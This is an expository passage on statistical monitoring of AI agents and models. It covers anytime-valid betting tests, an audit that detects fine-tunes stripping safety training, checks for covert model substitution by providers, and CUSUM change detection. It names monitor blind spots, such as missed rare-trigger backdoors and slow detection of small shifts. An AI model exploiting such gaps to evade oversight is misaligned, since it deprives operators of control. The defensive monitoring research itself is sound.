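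This matters when the operator does not know the normal rate. Suppose the null is that every episode has the same unknown chance p of a violation. A bet that pays a for a violation and b for none must then satisfy pa + (1 − p)b ≤ 1 for all p between 0 and 1. Setting p = 1 gives a ≤ 1, and setting p = 0 gives b ≤ 1, so no bet can make money. There is still an e-process, which divides the probability of the data under a chosen alternative by the highest probability that any constant rate gives them. Suppose 100 episodes with two violations are followed by 100 with ten. If the operator had bet beforehand on a change from 2% to 10% after episode 100, the e-process would now be about 22, which is enough for an alarm. The operator would not have needed to know the normal rate.

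The guarantee of an e-process applies only from the start of monitoring. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) distinguishes this from the stronger property of a test martingale, whose guarantee holds again from any later moment. An analyst can therefore switch from one test martingale to another at episode 300, multiplying the value accumulated so far by the second one's growth from that point. Switching between e-processes this way is unsafe, because an e-process's expected later value may exceed its current value even under the null.

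The condition must hold at every stopping time, not just at every fixed time. Suppose the operator computes a statistic separately for each batch, and it equals 20 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 1 for every batch, but a healthy agent will eventually produce a 20.

### "The rate is at most 2%"

Operators usually want an alarm if the violation rate is above 2%, so the null is composite, meaning that it includes every rate up to 2%. The likelihood ratio against the boundary rate of 2% is a valid test of this whole range because the bettor does not make money on average at any rate within it. At a true rate of 1%, for example, the bet on 10% has an expected multiplier of 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.918 = 0.96, and the expected multiplier reaches 1 only at 2%. Ramdas and colleagues report that no other valid statistic grows faster on average against a given rate above 2%. The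 only restriction is that the bettor may not bet on rates below 2%, since such bets would make money from an agent that is better than required.

The same calculation shows why the episodes need not be independent. Under a conditional null, the chance of a violation in the next episode given the past, pₜ, is at most 2%. The expected multiplier, 5pₜ + 0.918(1 − pₜ), is then at most 1. Within that limit, pₜ can vary between episodes. For example, it can be 0.3% for simple refunds and 2% for disputed ones, and it can depend on the agent's memory or the last customer's behavior.

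An operator who wants to predict how quickly the test will work must again assume independence. In AGENT-RISK, Zhao and colleagues bound the probability of wrongly certifying a harmful agent using only a condition on the probability of harm in each episode given the past, but their figures for power and average test length assume independent episodes.

A conditional null is stricter than one about averages. Suppose an agent violates policy in 1% of episodes on nine days out of ten and in 11% on the other. Its long-run average is 2%, but it breaks the conditional null on the bad day, and if that day comes first it will probably set off an alarm. Many operators would want that alarm, but those who care only about the average need a different test.

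### Auditing a changed model

So far the monitor has needed a number, such as 2%, to define normal behaviour. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a reference model instead. A company could use the test after fine-tuning a model that had passed its safety evaluation, and a regulator could use it if it suspects that a provider has altered a certified model. The auditor only needs to be able to send prompts to both versions.

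Each round of the test goes as follows:

1. The auditor sends the same prompt to the baseline model and the current model.
2. A behaviour function, such as a toxicity classifier, gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Call the scores b for the baseline and b′ for the current model.
3. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier rounds, converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. Its training pushes it to give the baseline's scores higher numbers than the current model's.
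4. The auditor computes the betting score S = [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε), where ε is the tolerated difference, and multiplies the wealth by S.
5. If the wealth reaches 1/α, the auditor declares a change. Otherwise the network trains on the new pair of scores and the next round begins.

The network is the learned bet. If the two models produce the same distribution of scores, the average of φ(b) − φ(b′) is zero for every network. The test measures the distance between the models as the largest value of this average that any permitted network could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator of S averages at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε is never more than exp(ε), S averages at most 1, as the guarantee requires.

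The division that allows for tolerance reduces the wealth at every prompt. With ε = 0.0038 it removes 0.38% per prompt, and with ε = 0.076 it shrinks the wealth about 2,000-fold over 100 prompts. The test can detect something only if the network's bets grow the wealth by more than the division shrinks it.

Richter and colleagues first tried the test with no tolerance. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) to remove the safety training, saving ten altered versions of each. The prompts came from a public collection designed to elicit toxic text. With α at 5% and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it detected more distant versions sooner. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%, but with only 24 runs per model,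 that means at most one false alarm for each.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks and tested whether this changed its toxicity. At the lowest tolerance, equal to the distance between Llama 3 and itself with different sampling settings, the test flagged all five versions in every run. It detected changes less often as the tolerance approached the true distance, as it should. The most toxic version was trained on a mixture of tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes. It was more toxic than a version tuned to refuse less, which the researchers had included for reference. In two settings the test raised three false alarms in 24 runs. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more would occur about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a fault in the test.

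In the last experiment, the current model translated better than the baseline, averaging 0.297 against 0.168 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations. The test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. An alarm therefore indicates only that the models differ, and the operator has to check the scores to see whether the current model is worse.

The test needs a behaviour function, and Richter and colleagues note that no one has a reliable one for deception or deliberate underperformance. It will probably miss a backdoor that only a rare prompt can trigger. It also requires the old model to remain available, and to test an agent, the auditor would have to run every task twice in matching environments. The experiments are early work on small models that answered single prompts.

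Later work applies the betting approach to commercial services. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a provider overstates the number of tokens, the units of text it bills for. The auditor's bet wins when the reported count exceeds an estimate of the number the text should need. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) looks for providers that secretly answer some queries with another model. *SLICE* (2026) estimates the share of queries the substitute handles, using a confidence sequence, a range of plausible values that remains valid however often the auditor updates it. The auditor finds this range by testing every possible share at once and keeping those the tests have not rejected.

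*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets the auditor choose each new test case based on earlier results, much as people do when searching for failures. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) builds on this test for continuous streams of data such as text.

### Agents that depart from an agreed strategy

Some systems specify an agent's normal behaviour as a strategy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, an automated trader may have to follow a risk policy, or a self-driving car may have to follow coordination rules it shares with other cars. In *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (first posted January 2026), Gauthier, Bach and Jordan test whether agents keep to such a strategy.

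After observing action a in situation s, the monitor multiplies the balance by π₁(a | s) / π(a | s), the action's probability under a suspected deviation divided by its probability under the agreed strategy. With n agents, the monitor keeps one balance for each and raises the alarm when any balance reaches n/α, which limits the chance of any false accusation to α. The average detection time is at most about log(n/α) divided by the growth rate, plus a constant for overshoot.

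An agent's deviation can rarely be specified in advance, so Gauthier and colleagues average the likelihood ratios over a set of possible deviations, just as the bettor divided the stake among four violation rates. In their simulated chase on a 10 × 10 grid, the predator was supposed to move at random but mixed in some deliberate pursuit, in a proportion not given to the monitor. Even with the averaging, detection time grew as one over the square of that proportion. This is the best possible scaling, and the same as in a simulated soccer game where the monitor was given the size of the deviation.

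Because of the square, a deviation half as large takes about four times as long to detect. Violation rates behave similarly, and evidence against the 2% null grows 3.6 times as fast at a rate of 4% as at 3%.

A second version of the test, which does not need the strategy, checks whether the players of a repeated game are in equilibrium, meaning that none could gain by switching to another action. The monitor bets that a particular switch would have increased a player's payoff. The ideal bet size equals the gain from switching, η, which is unknown, so the monitor spreads its stake over all bet sizes. Spreading the stake adds log(4/η) + 0.4 to the logarithm of the threshold in the upper bound on the average detection time. With a threshold of 20 and a gain of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, this term rises from 3.0 to 7.1.

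The equilibrium test assumes that the players draw their actions from the same joint distribution in every round, and it requires knowing what the actions they didn't take would have paid. The strategy test requires exact action probabilities, which an operator can compute for a small grid game but seldom has for an agent that writes free text and calls tools. All the experiments are simulations of simple games.

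### How conservative these tests are

A common objection to anytime-valid tests is that their guarantee reduces their power. To show the size of this loss in the running example, the table compares three monitors over the first 100 episodes, using exact counts. The fixed-size test raises its alarm at the fifth violation and cannot be used after episode 100.

| | False alarm by episode 100, 2% rate | Caught by episode 50, 10% rate | Caught by episode 100, 10% rate |
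|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size test | 5.1% | 57% | 98% |
| Anytime-valid, all on 10% | 2.7% | 70% | 92% |
| Anytime-valid, divided among four rates | 1.9% | 64% | 91% |

By episode 100, the anytime-valid tests have missed 8% or 9% of bad agents, while the fixed-size test has missed only 2%. Part of the gap exists because the anytime-valid tests have used less of their false-alarm allowance and can keep monitoring. A fixed-size test that waits for a sixth violation has a 1.5% false-alarm rate and catches 94% of bad agents, so at similar false-alarm rates the anytime-valid tests catch only about three percentage points fewer. At episode 50, the anytime-valid tests have caught more bad agents than the fixed-size test, because an early cluster of violations can trigger them before the fifth violation.

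The loss is larger for small changes. At a 4% rate, a single test after 1,000 episodes would catch about 98% of bad agents with a 5% false-alarm rate. The divided stake needs more than 1,000 episodes in roughly one run in eight, but it averages 553, while the fixed-size test that misses 5% of such agents always needs about 760.

In experiments on language-model services, a betting test detected substituted models quickly but almost always missed a change in temperature (the randomness setting). In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, a substitute model answered 30% of the queries, and the auditor could send up to 200. The betting test needed about 28 queries on average to detect a model of a different size from the same family and about 68 to detect a distinct model, with over 99% success. These numbers were comparable to those of a test with a fixed budget. When only the temperature differed,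 the betting test raised an alarm within the 200-query limit in 1% of runs.

Power therefore matters most when data are scarce and the end is fixed. For example, if a developer can pay for exactly 100 runs in a release test and will look at the results once, an ordinary fixed-size test is the better choice. If the developer plans a few looks, a reasonable compromise is a group-sequential test, a method from clinical trials that divides the allowed false-alarm probability among looks planned in advance. These tests normally require a maximum sample size, so they don't suit open-ended deployments. Lindon, a researcher at Netflix, considers anytime-valid tests clearly better for checking software updates in real time, because the data arrive continuously and every minute of delay harms users.

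A badly chosen bet can reduce a test's power far more than the guarantee does. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that a valid e-process can have no power at all. For example, a bettor who never bets keeps a balance of 1 forever and so never raises any alarm, true or false.

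## Change-point detectors

A sequential test compares two hypotheses about the whole stream. In the running example, the violation rate has been either 2% or 10% since the first episode. Neither hypothesis describes an agent that works well for weeks and then gets worse, for instance because a provider has updated the model behind it.

### An unknown change time

Change-point detection makes the time of the change part of the hypotheses. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) sets out the basic problem. Scores before time ν follow one distribution, f₀, and scores from ν onwards follow another, f₁. The value of ν is unknown in advance, and it is infinite if no change ever occurs. The null hypothesis is thus that the rate stays at 2% forever. The alternative is a family of hypotheses, one for each possible start of the change: a 10% rate from episode 1, from episode 2, and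 so on.

The log-likelihood ratio for a change at episode k sums the same terms as the SPRT, +1.609 for each violation and −0.085 for each episode without one, but only from episode k onwards. Earlier episodes contribute zero because the violation rate is 2% under both hypotheses.

A long run of normal episodes therefore no longer delays the alarm. If the rate rises to 10% after 1,000 normal episodes, a ratio computed from episode 1 takes about 640 more episodes to reach log 20, the bettor's alarm threshold, while one computed from the change takes about 36.

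### CUSUM by hand

Since the operator doesn't know when the change began, Page's CUSUM uses the start that fits the data best. The statistic at episode t is the largest log-likelihood ratio over all possible starts k, or zero if every one of them is negative. The operator does not have to recompute them all, because the maximum follows a simple recursion:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ), with C₀ = 0,

where zₜ is 1.609 or −0.085. The alarm comes when Cₜ reaches a threshold b. The operator has to store only one number, which Wang and Xie suggest is the reason for the method's popularity.

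Suppose an agent has completed 100 episodes without a violation, and b is 4.61, a likelihood ratio of 100. The next dozen episodes contain four violations:

| Episode | Violation | Log-likelihood ratio since episode 1 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | no | −8.60 | 0 |
| 102 | no | −8.69 | 0 |
| 103 | yes | −7.08 | 1.61 |
| 104 | no | −7.16 | 1.52 |
| 105 | yes | −5.55 | 3.13 |
| 106 | no | −5.64 | 3.05 |
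| 107 | no | −5.72 | 2.96 |
| 108 | no | −5.81 | 2.88 |
| 109 | no | −5.89 | 2.79 |
| 110 | yes | −4.28 | 4.40 |
| 111 | no | −4.37 | 4.32 |
| 112 | yes | −2.76 | 5.93 |

CUSUM raises the alarm at episode 112. At that point, the log-likelihood ratio since episode 1 is still negative, so a test that assumes a constant rate would favour the 2% rate.

### Shiryaev–Roberts and the generalised likelihood ratio

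The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios of all possible starts instead of taking the largest. If Lₜ is the multiplier for episode t (5 or 0.918), the recursion is

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × Lₜ, with R₀ = 0.

In the gambling picture, the bettor opens a new account with one unit before every episode and bets all the accounts on a 10% rate. R is the total across the accounts, and CUSUM is the logarithm of the largest balance, with a floor at zero. R is about 11 after the 100 clean episodes and about 4,860 by episode 112. The procedure based on R grew out of a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to the change time. It is exactly optimal when the criterion is the delay summed over all possible change times, rather than the delay at the worst one.

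Both procedures need a fixed alternative, here a rate of 10%. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) procedure searches over the new rate as well as the start, using the rate that best fits the data since each possible start. From episode 103 to episode 112 the observed rate is 40%, and the GLR statistic is 9.0, compared with 5.9 for CUSUM. But a single violation is enough to raise the GLR statistic to log 50, or 3.9, because the best-fitting rate for that one episode is 100%. The GLR threshold has to be higher to allow for the wider search.

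The GLR procedure also needs more computation, because in general it has to keep the whole history. Searching only the last w observations reduces the computation. Wang and Xie report that little is lost if w is at least log γ / D, where γ is the desired average number of observations between false alarms and D is the information per observation for the smallest change of interest. With γ at 1,000 episodes and a smallest change from 2% to 4%, the window must cover about 870 episodes. An adaptive CUSUM needs less computation. It estimates the new rate from a shorter stretch of recent data and uses that estimate in the ordinary recursion.

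### Run length and delay

Because CUSUM resets, it will eventually raise a false alarm on any healthy agent, when enough violations happen close together. Its false-alarm probability over an endless deployment is therefore 100%, so statisticians instead use the average run length (ARL), the mean number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed.

Detection delay depends on when the change occurs and on the value of the statistic at that moment. Lorden's measure is the worst-case expected delay over all change times and all histories before the change. Moshe Pollak's milder measure instead averages over the histories that have not yet raised an alarm. The two measures are equal for CUSUM. Its expected delay is longest when the statistic is at zero when the change occurs, because any higher value is already closer to the alarm threshold.

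Wang and Xie give a short proof that the ARL of CUSUM exceeds eᵇ. The proof divides the stream into attempts, each of which starts with the statistic at zero and ends when the statistic reaches the threshold b or resets. Under the null, the likelihood ratio starts each attempt at 1 and its expected value does not change, so the chance that the ratio reaches eᵇ is at most e⁻ᵇ. A false alarm therefore takes at least eᵇ attempts on average, and each attempt lasts at least one episode.

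In the running example, one can compute both quantities exactly:

| Alarm at a likelihood ratio of | Guaranteed ARL | Actual ARL at 2% | Worst-case average delay at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 episodes | 570 | 31 |
| 100 | 100 | 3,400 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 33,800 | 78 |

The actual ARL is about 30 times the guaranteed one. Most of the difference arises because an attempt continues only if it begins with a violation, so even at a 10% violation rate, nine attempts in ten end at once. Overshoot accounts for much of the rest. An operator who wanted 1,000 episodes between false alarms and relied only on the guarantee would set the threshold far too high and detect a bad agent later than necessary. For an agent that completes 100 tasks a day, a threshold of 100 gives about one false alarm a month.

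In 1971 Lorden proved that there is a limit to how fast any detector can be. Write D for the average gain in the log-likelihood ratio per observation after the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. If the ARL is at least γ, then for large γ the worst-case delay cannot be much smaller than

log γ / D.

CUSUM attains this limit. In 1986 George Moustakides showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal even when γ is small, meaning that no detector with an ARL at least as long has a smaller worst-case delay by Lorden's measure.

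The formula is more useful for estimating how delay grows with the ARL than for estimating the delay itself. In the example D is 0.0843, so a tenfold increase in the ARL should add log 10 / 0.0843, or 27 episodes, to the delay. This matches the table, where the delay rises from 51 to 78. Making false alarms much rarer therefore adds little delay, as long as D is not too small. But dividing log 3,400 by 0.0843 gives 96 episodes, nearly twice the true delay, because the formula leaves out the constant factor of about 30.

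Both theorems assume that the operator knows the two distributions and that the observations are independent. Wang and Xie note that the limit extends to dependent data if the average log-likelihood ratio converges to a constant, but the operator then has to use the correct conditional probabilities. Xie suggests that for language models the natural thing to detect is a change in the distribution of the next score given the past, after which the behaviour may keep changing. An agent whose memory fills up with its own errors would be an example, since no single f₁ describes its behaviour after the change.

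### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, keep the run-length guarantee without assuming known distributions or independent data. They define an e-detector as a non-negative process M that satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ and every distribution that counts as normal. An alarm at M ≥ 1/α then gives an ARL of at least 1/α.

The bettor opens a new account with one unit of money before every episode, so by episode τ she has put in τ units. If the games are fair or unfavorable to her, the expected total in her accounts is at most the amount she has put in. If an alarm is raised only when the total reaches 100, she must therefore have put in at least 100 units on average by then, which takes at least 100 episodes.

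Shin and colleagues build an e-detector by starting a new e-process at every observation. Summing the e-processes gives a version of Shiryaev–Roberts, and taking the largest gives a version of CUSUM. The usual recursions for both still work if each multiplier averages at most 1 given the past. As with the earlier betting tests, the episodes need not be independent, so the guarantee of at least 100 episodes covers any agent whose chance of a violation never exceeds 2%. The 3,400 figure applies only to independent episodes with a rate of exactly 2%.

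Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version when the operator can't work out the actual ARL. At the same threshold, it has the same guarantee as CUSUM and never raises an alarm later, because it sums the non-negative terms and CUSUM takes only the largest. In the dozen episodes above, it reaches 100 at episode 105, seven episodes before CUSUM.

That speed comes partly from more frequent false alarms. If episodes are independent and the violation rate is 2%, the bets are exactly fair, so the ARL equals the average total at the alarm. The total is below 100 one episode before the alarm, and a violation turns a total of R into 5(R + 1), so the ARL is between 100 and 505 episodes, compared with 3,400 for CUSUM. An operator who trusts the independent model is better off calibrating CUSUM to that model.

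The same construction works for graded scores and for other null hypotheses that don't specify a full distribution. Shin and colleagues applied it to the point difference in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that the difference stays within 80 points and that the team's average was −1 or worse before any change. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. This is a single retrospective example with a known answer. The betting audit by Richter and colleagues, which compares a model with its earlier version, could become a change detector in the same way, since its betting scores also average at most 1 when the models agree.

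An e-detector guarantees the average run length (ARL), but Shin and colleagues prove limits on the detection delay only for certain classes of data, assuming that the data after the change are independent of the data before it. The operator must still define what counts as normal.

### A CUSUM tuned to the wrong change

An agent may go wrong at a rate the operator did not expect. A CUSUM designed for 10% has a break-even rate of 5.0%, the same as the SPRT, so its statistic tends to fall if an agent's rate rises only to 4%. The bettor, who never resets, will probably never catch such an agent. CUSUM always catches it eventually because each reset restarts the test, but detection may be slow.

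Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, show how the detection delay grows with the ARL, A, for any detector that adds a fixed score for each outcome and resets at zero. The delay grows in proportion to log A if the statistic rises on average after the change, as (log A)² if it neither rises nor falls on average, and as a power of A if it falls on average. In the last case, the statistic reaches the threshold only through a chance cluster of violations. False alarms arise the same way, and the change only makes such clusters more common.

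For the 10% CUSUM and an agent at 4%, the power is 0.273, the exponent that also appeared in the analysis of the bettor's balance. The table compares this CUSUM with one designed for 4%, again using exact calculations:

| CUSUM designed for | ARL at 2% | Delay at 10% | Delay at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,400 episodes | 51 | 362 |
| 4% | 3,400 | 62 | 291 |
| 10% | 34,000 | 78 | 972 |
| 4% | 34,000 | 105 | 557 |

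With one false alarm a month, a detector designed for the larger change takes about 70 extra episodes to raise the alarm when the rate rises to 4%. With one false alarm a year, it takes over 400 extra. A detector designed for the smaller change takes only 11 to 27 extra episodes when the rate rises to 10%. When the operator knows only a range for the new rate, Zhou and colleagues recommend designing for its lower end, which gives the best worst case to a first approximation.

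Some change-point theory was developed for the memories that some agents keep. An agent that has worked out an answer in several steps can store it and later reuse it in one step, which saves time until the underlying facts change. Systems such as ExpeL and ACE decide whether to keep a stored item by counting votes for and against it. Suppose a counter adds 1 for each failure, subtracts 1 for each success and never goes below zero. If a healthy memory fails 5% of the time, this counter is exactly a CUSUM designed to detect a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 95%, although nobody chose the 95% rate.

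A change in the facts may affect only some of the questions a memory answers, raising its failure rate from 5% to 25%. The counter then falls by half a point per use on average, and its detection delay grows as A to the power 0.373. A CUSUM designed for a 25% failure rate would weigh one failure about as heavily as seven successes. With an ARL of about 160,000 uses, it detects the change after 41 uses, 5.7 times as fast as the equal-vote counter.

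Counters without a floor at zero do worse because a memory can build up credit while it is healthy. In the same example, a stale memory has at least a 50% chance of never being retired under ACE's rule and at least an 89% chance under ExpeL's.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with five open language models on questions about a knowledge base whose facts they edited. They tracked 156 stale memories across all the models. Counter rules in the style of ExpeL and ACE still had about half of these memories in use at the end, compared with 2% for a CUSUM that used each memory's own likelihood ratio. The average delay, capped at 10,000 uses per memory, was about 4,000 uses for the counters and 67 for the CUSUM.

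Most of that gap comes from the missing floor rather than the choice of weights. On 217 memories that had gone only partly stale, a counter with equal votes and a floor needed 1.2 to 1.5 times as many uses as the best weighting tested, far less than the theoretical example suggests. The experiments also used exact checks of each answer, models with at most 8 billion parameters, and simplified versions of the original systems with one vote per checked use. Operators whose verifier is a judge model can expect noisier results.

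### Monitoring inference providers

*You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to companies that host open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies may offer the same model, but its accuracy can differ between them and drop without notice. The paper's router, FACET, sends queries to a cheap provider only after that provider has passed a test on the type of task in question, and then monitors its answers.

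The monitor is a CUSUM on whether each answer is correct. The normal rate is the provider's accuracy when it passed the test, and the alternative is a fixed lower accuracy. The threshold is log 100, as in the hand-worked example. FACET stops using the provider after an alarm, so the harm depends on the detection delay and not on how long the fault lasts.

He and colleagues give the expected delay as at most about the threshold divided by the information per answer. For a small drop Δ from an accuracy of μ, the information is roughly

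Δ² / (2μ(1 − μ)),

so the delay grows as one over the square of the drop. For a provider with 90% accuracy, the bound is about 104 answers for a drop to 80% and 376 for a drop to 85%. In simulations, the delay followed the predicted pattern closely over the range of drops they tried.

The formula assumes that the alternative matches the actual drop. FACET has to fix its alternative before the provider deteriorates, so the analysis by Zhou and colleagues applies whenever the actual drop differs from that alternative. If accuracy falls too little to pass the break-even point, the delay will be much longer than the inverse-square rule predicts.

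In replays of recorded answers, a router that re-tested all providers every 400 rounds sent 14.3% of queries to providers below the required accuracy, because a provider could deteriorate just after a test. FACET kept this share below 1%. A control experiment indicates that continuous monitoring was responsible, since adding FACET's monitor to the first router reduced its share to between 0.3% and 0.5%.

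There is less evidence from live use. FACET ran for 36 hours with 12 providers and 538 queries, but no provider's quality dropped, so the CUSUM had nothing to detect. FACET's performance also depends on the verifier. In a simulation where a judge marked 70% of a deteriorating provider's wrong answers as correct, 7.4% of queries went to providers below the required accuracy. Scoring the test questions against known answers and auditing 5% of live answers in the same way reduced that share to 2.3%.

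### When the change began

An alarm indicates that something has changed, but not when. The operator needs to know when the change began in order to decide which episodes to review and which refunds to reverse. CUSUM provides an estimate without extra computation, because the starting point that best fits the data is always the episode after the statistic was last at zero. In the dozen episodes above, the alarm comes at episode 112, and the estimated start of the change is episode 103.

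An estimate of when the change happened can be rough when violations are rare. Moving the change one violation-free episode earlier lowers the likelihood by only 8%, so a change at episode 90 is still a third as likely as one at episode 103. A careful operator would also review some episodes from before the estimated change.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) treats the two times as separate problems. Its method, PITMonitor, monitors models that predict a full probability distribution for a numerical outcome. For each prediction, it computes the probability the model had given to outcomes no larger than the one that occurred. If the model's predictions are well calibrated, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. PITMonitor tests only whether their distribution stays the same, so it needs no baseline period and does not flag miscalibration that was present from the start.

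PITMonitor raises its alarm using a betting test. It ranks each new value among all the values so far. While nothing changes, every rank is equally likely. The test uses the pattern of past ranks to bet on the next one, and it spreads the initial stake over all possible change times, with less on later ones. Because the stakes add up to one unit, the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor is at most α.

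After an alarm, a separate calculation estimates when the change happened. For each possible change time, it compares how well a uniform distribution and a non-uniform one explain the ranks since then, and it picks the time with the strongest evidence for the non-uniform one.

Farran tested the method on FriedmanDrift, a synthetic benchmark, with 10,000 streams of 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after it. The table gives average delays and errors, in observations, for PITMonitor and for ADWIN, a widely used detector that adjusts the length of its data window:

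| Type of change | PITMonitor's delay | ADWIN's delay | Error in PITMonitor's change time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, everywhere | 77 | 27 | 1.2 |
| Gradual, everywhere | 189 | 27 | 6.8 |
| Local, growing in three stages | 1,919 | 115 | 1,839 |

For the sudden change, the alarm came 77 observations late, but the estimated change time was off by only about one observation. The delay improves the estimate because it provides more observations from after the change.

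ADWIN performed better than PITMonitor on both measures. It raised false alarms in 0.9% of streams, compared with 3.8% for PITMonitor, and caught 99.1% of changes, compared with 96.2%. PITMonitor's two rates add up to 100%, so it failed only on streams where a false alarm came before the change. However, its false-alarm guarantee holds for streams of any length, while ADWIN's covers only one window at a time. Several other detectors raised false alarms in over 90% of streams, but Farran ran them all with their default settings, so these results are weak evidence of how a tuned CUSUM would perform.

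PITMonitor has weaknesses that matter for agents. It needs the true outcome for every prediction, and most agents do not state probability distributions. It also raises an alarm when calibration improves. After a long stable period, it may miss a change altogether because the new values gradually become part of the comparison group and their ranks look normal again.

The operator can also use the estimated change time to decide which old data to discard. Xie points out that after a change, earlier calibration guarantees may no longer hold and the operator may have to rebuild them under the new conditions. Using the estimate this way works well if there was one clear change. In the three-stage case, PITMonitor's estimate usually pointed to the strongest stage instead of the first. An operator who reviewed only the observations after the estimated time would have missed, on average, more than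 1,800 earlier observations made after the first stage began.

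## Lifetime error rates and run lengths compared

An anytime-valid sequential test lets the operator hold the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. A CUSUM change-point detector will eventually raise a false alarm even if the agent stays healthy, so the operator can only choose how long that takes on average. The lifetime limit is stricter, but a test that meets it is slower to detect changes that come late.

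### What an average run length promises

An average run length of 1,000 episodes doesn't mean that the operator can expect 1,000 quiet episodes. While the agent is normal, a CUSUM keeps returning to zero, and each return erases the past. The chance of a false alarm in the next episode is therefore about the same at any time, so the waiting time has roughly an exponential distribution. The chance of a false alarm within m episodes is then

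1 − exp(−m/ARL).

With an ARL of 1,000, this gives 10% for the first 100 episodes, 63% for the first 1,000 and 95% for the first 3,000.

In *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, Pollak and Tartakovsky proved that, for a class of detectors that includes CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, the exponential approximation becomes accurate as the threshold rises. Because an exponential distribution has only one parameter, the ARL then determines the false-alarm risk over any period.

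The operator can also use the formula to check the null hypothesis. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applied a change detector to the blood tests of heart-attack patients. With an ARL of about 180 measurements, the formula predicts an alarm within 60 measurements for 28% of patients whose levels never change. The actual figure among survivors was 39%. At a higher threshold, the formula predicts 5%, and the actual figure was 23%. The paper concludes that potassium levels change in survivors too, though less than in patients who died. If monitors on supposedly healthy agents raise alarms several times as often as predicted, the agents' behaviour is probably less stable than the null hypothesis assumes.

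The formula requires the actual ARL, not the guaranteed minimum. For the CUSUM with its threshold at log 1,000, the actual ARL is 33,800 episodes, so the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 episodes is 3%, rather than the 63% calculated from the guaranteed ARL of 1,000. Over a year at 100 episodes a day, the chance of a false alarm is 66%.

### A change after 1,000 normal episodes

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 episodes at the normal 2% violation rate, and the rate then rises to 10%. To compare three monitors on this case, we divide the evidence each still needs to raise an alarm by its average gain per episode, which gives a first-order estimate of how many episodes it takes to detect the change.

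The first monitor is a single likelihood ratio that starts at deployment and raises an alarm when it reaches 20. Its logarithm falls by 0.0513 per normal episode, so it is about −51 when the change occurs. It then rises by 0.0843 per episode, so reaching the threshold of log 20 ≈ 3.0 takes (51.3 + 3.0)/0.0843 ≈ 640 episodes. Each normal episode before the change adds about 0.6 episodes to the delay.

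The delay varies a good deal between agents. The 1,000 normal episodes contain 20 violations on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4, and each fewer violation adds about 20 episodes to the delay.

The second monitor is a CUSUM with its threshold at log 1,000, or 6.9. Starting from zero, it takes about 6.9/0.0843, or 82, episodes to reach it. This estimate is close to the exact 78 because it ignores both overshoot and the resets, whose effects nearly cancel.

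The third monitor keeps the lifetime guarantee but restarts the test before every episode. As with an e-detector, the bettor opens a new account each time, but now all the accounts share one initial unit of money. The account that opens at episode j receives

wⱼ = 1/(j(j + 1)),

and these amounts add up to exactly 1. Until an account opens, its share stays in cash. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%. Farran, whose PITMonitor uses these weights, shows that the operator needs to store only one number for the opened accounts:

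Mₜ = Lₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + wₜ),

where Lₜ is the multiplier for episode t.

The account that opens at episode 1,001, just as the rate rises, has lost nothing during the normal period. But it receives only about a millionth of the money, so its likelihood ratio must reach 20 × 1,001 × 1,002, or about 20 million, to raise the alarm alone. The natural logarithm of 20 million is 16.8, and the log likelihood ratio grows by an average of 0.0843 per episode, so this takes about 16.8/0.0843, or 200, episodes.

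The estimate of 200 is too high because it counts only one account. The accounts from the preceding few dozen episodes have lost little, and together they hold at least 11 times as much as the new one. Including them reduces the evidence needed by log 12, or 2.5, and shortens the delay by about 30 episodes, although overshoot adds a few episodes back.

The table repeats the first-order calculation for other change times. Its last column uses weights that fall more slowly, from Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*:

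| Normal episodes before the change | One ratio from deployment | CUSUM at log 1,000 | Restarts with weights 1/(j(j + 1)) | Restarts with slower weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 82 | 145 | 131 |
| 1,000 | 640 | 82 | 200 | 168 |
| 10,000 | 6,100 | 82 | 254 | 202 |
| 100,000 | 61,000 | 82 | 309 | 234 |

The single ratio detects a change faster than the restarts if the change comes within about the first 200 episodes. After that, it quickly becomes useless.

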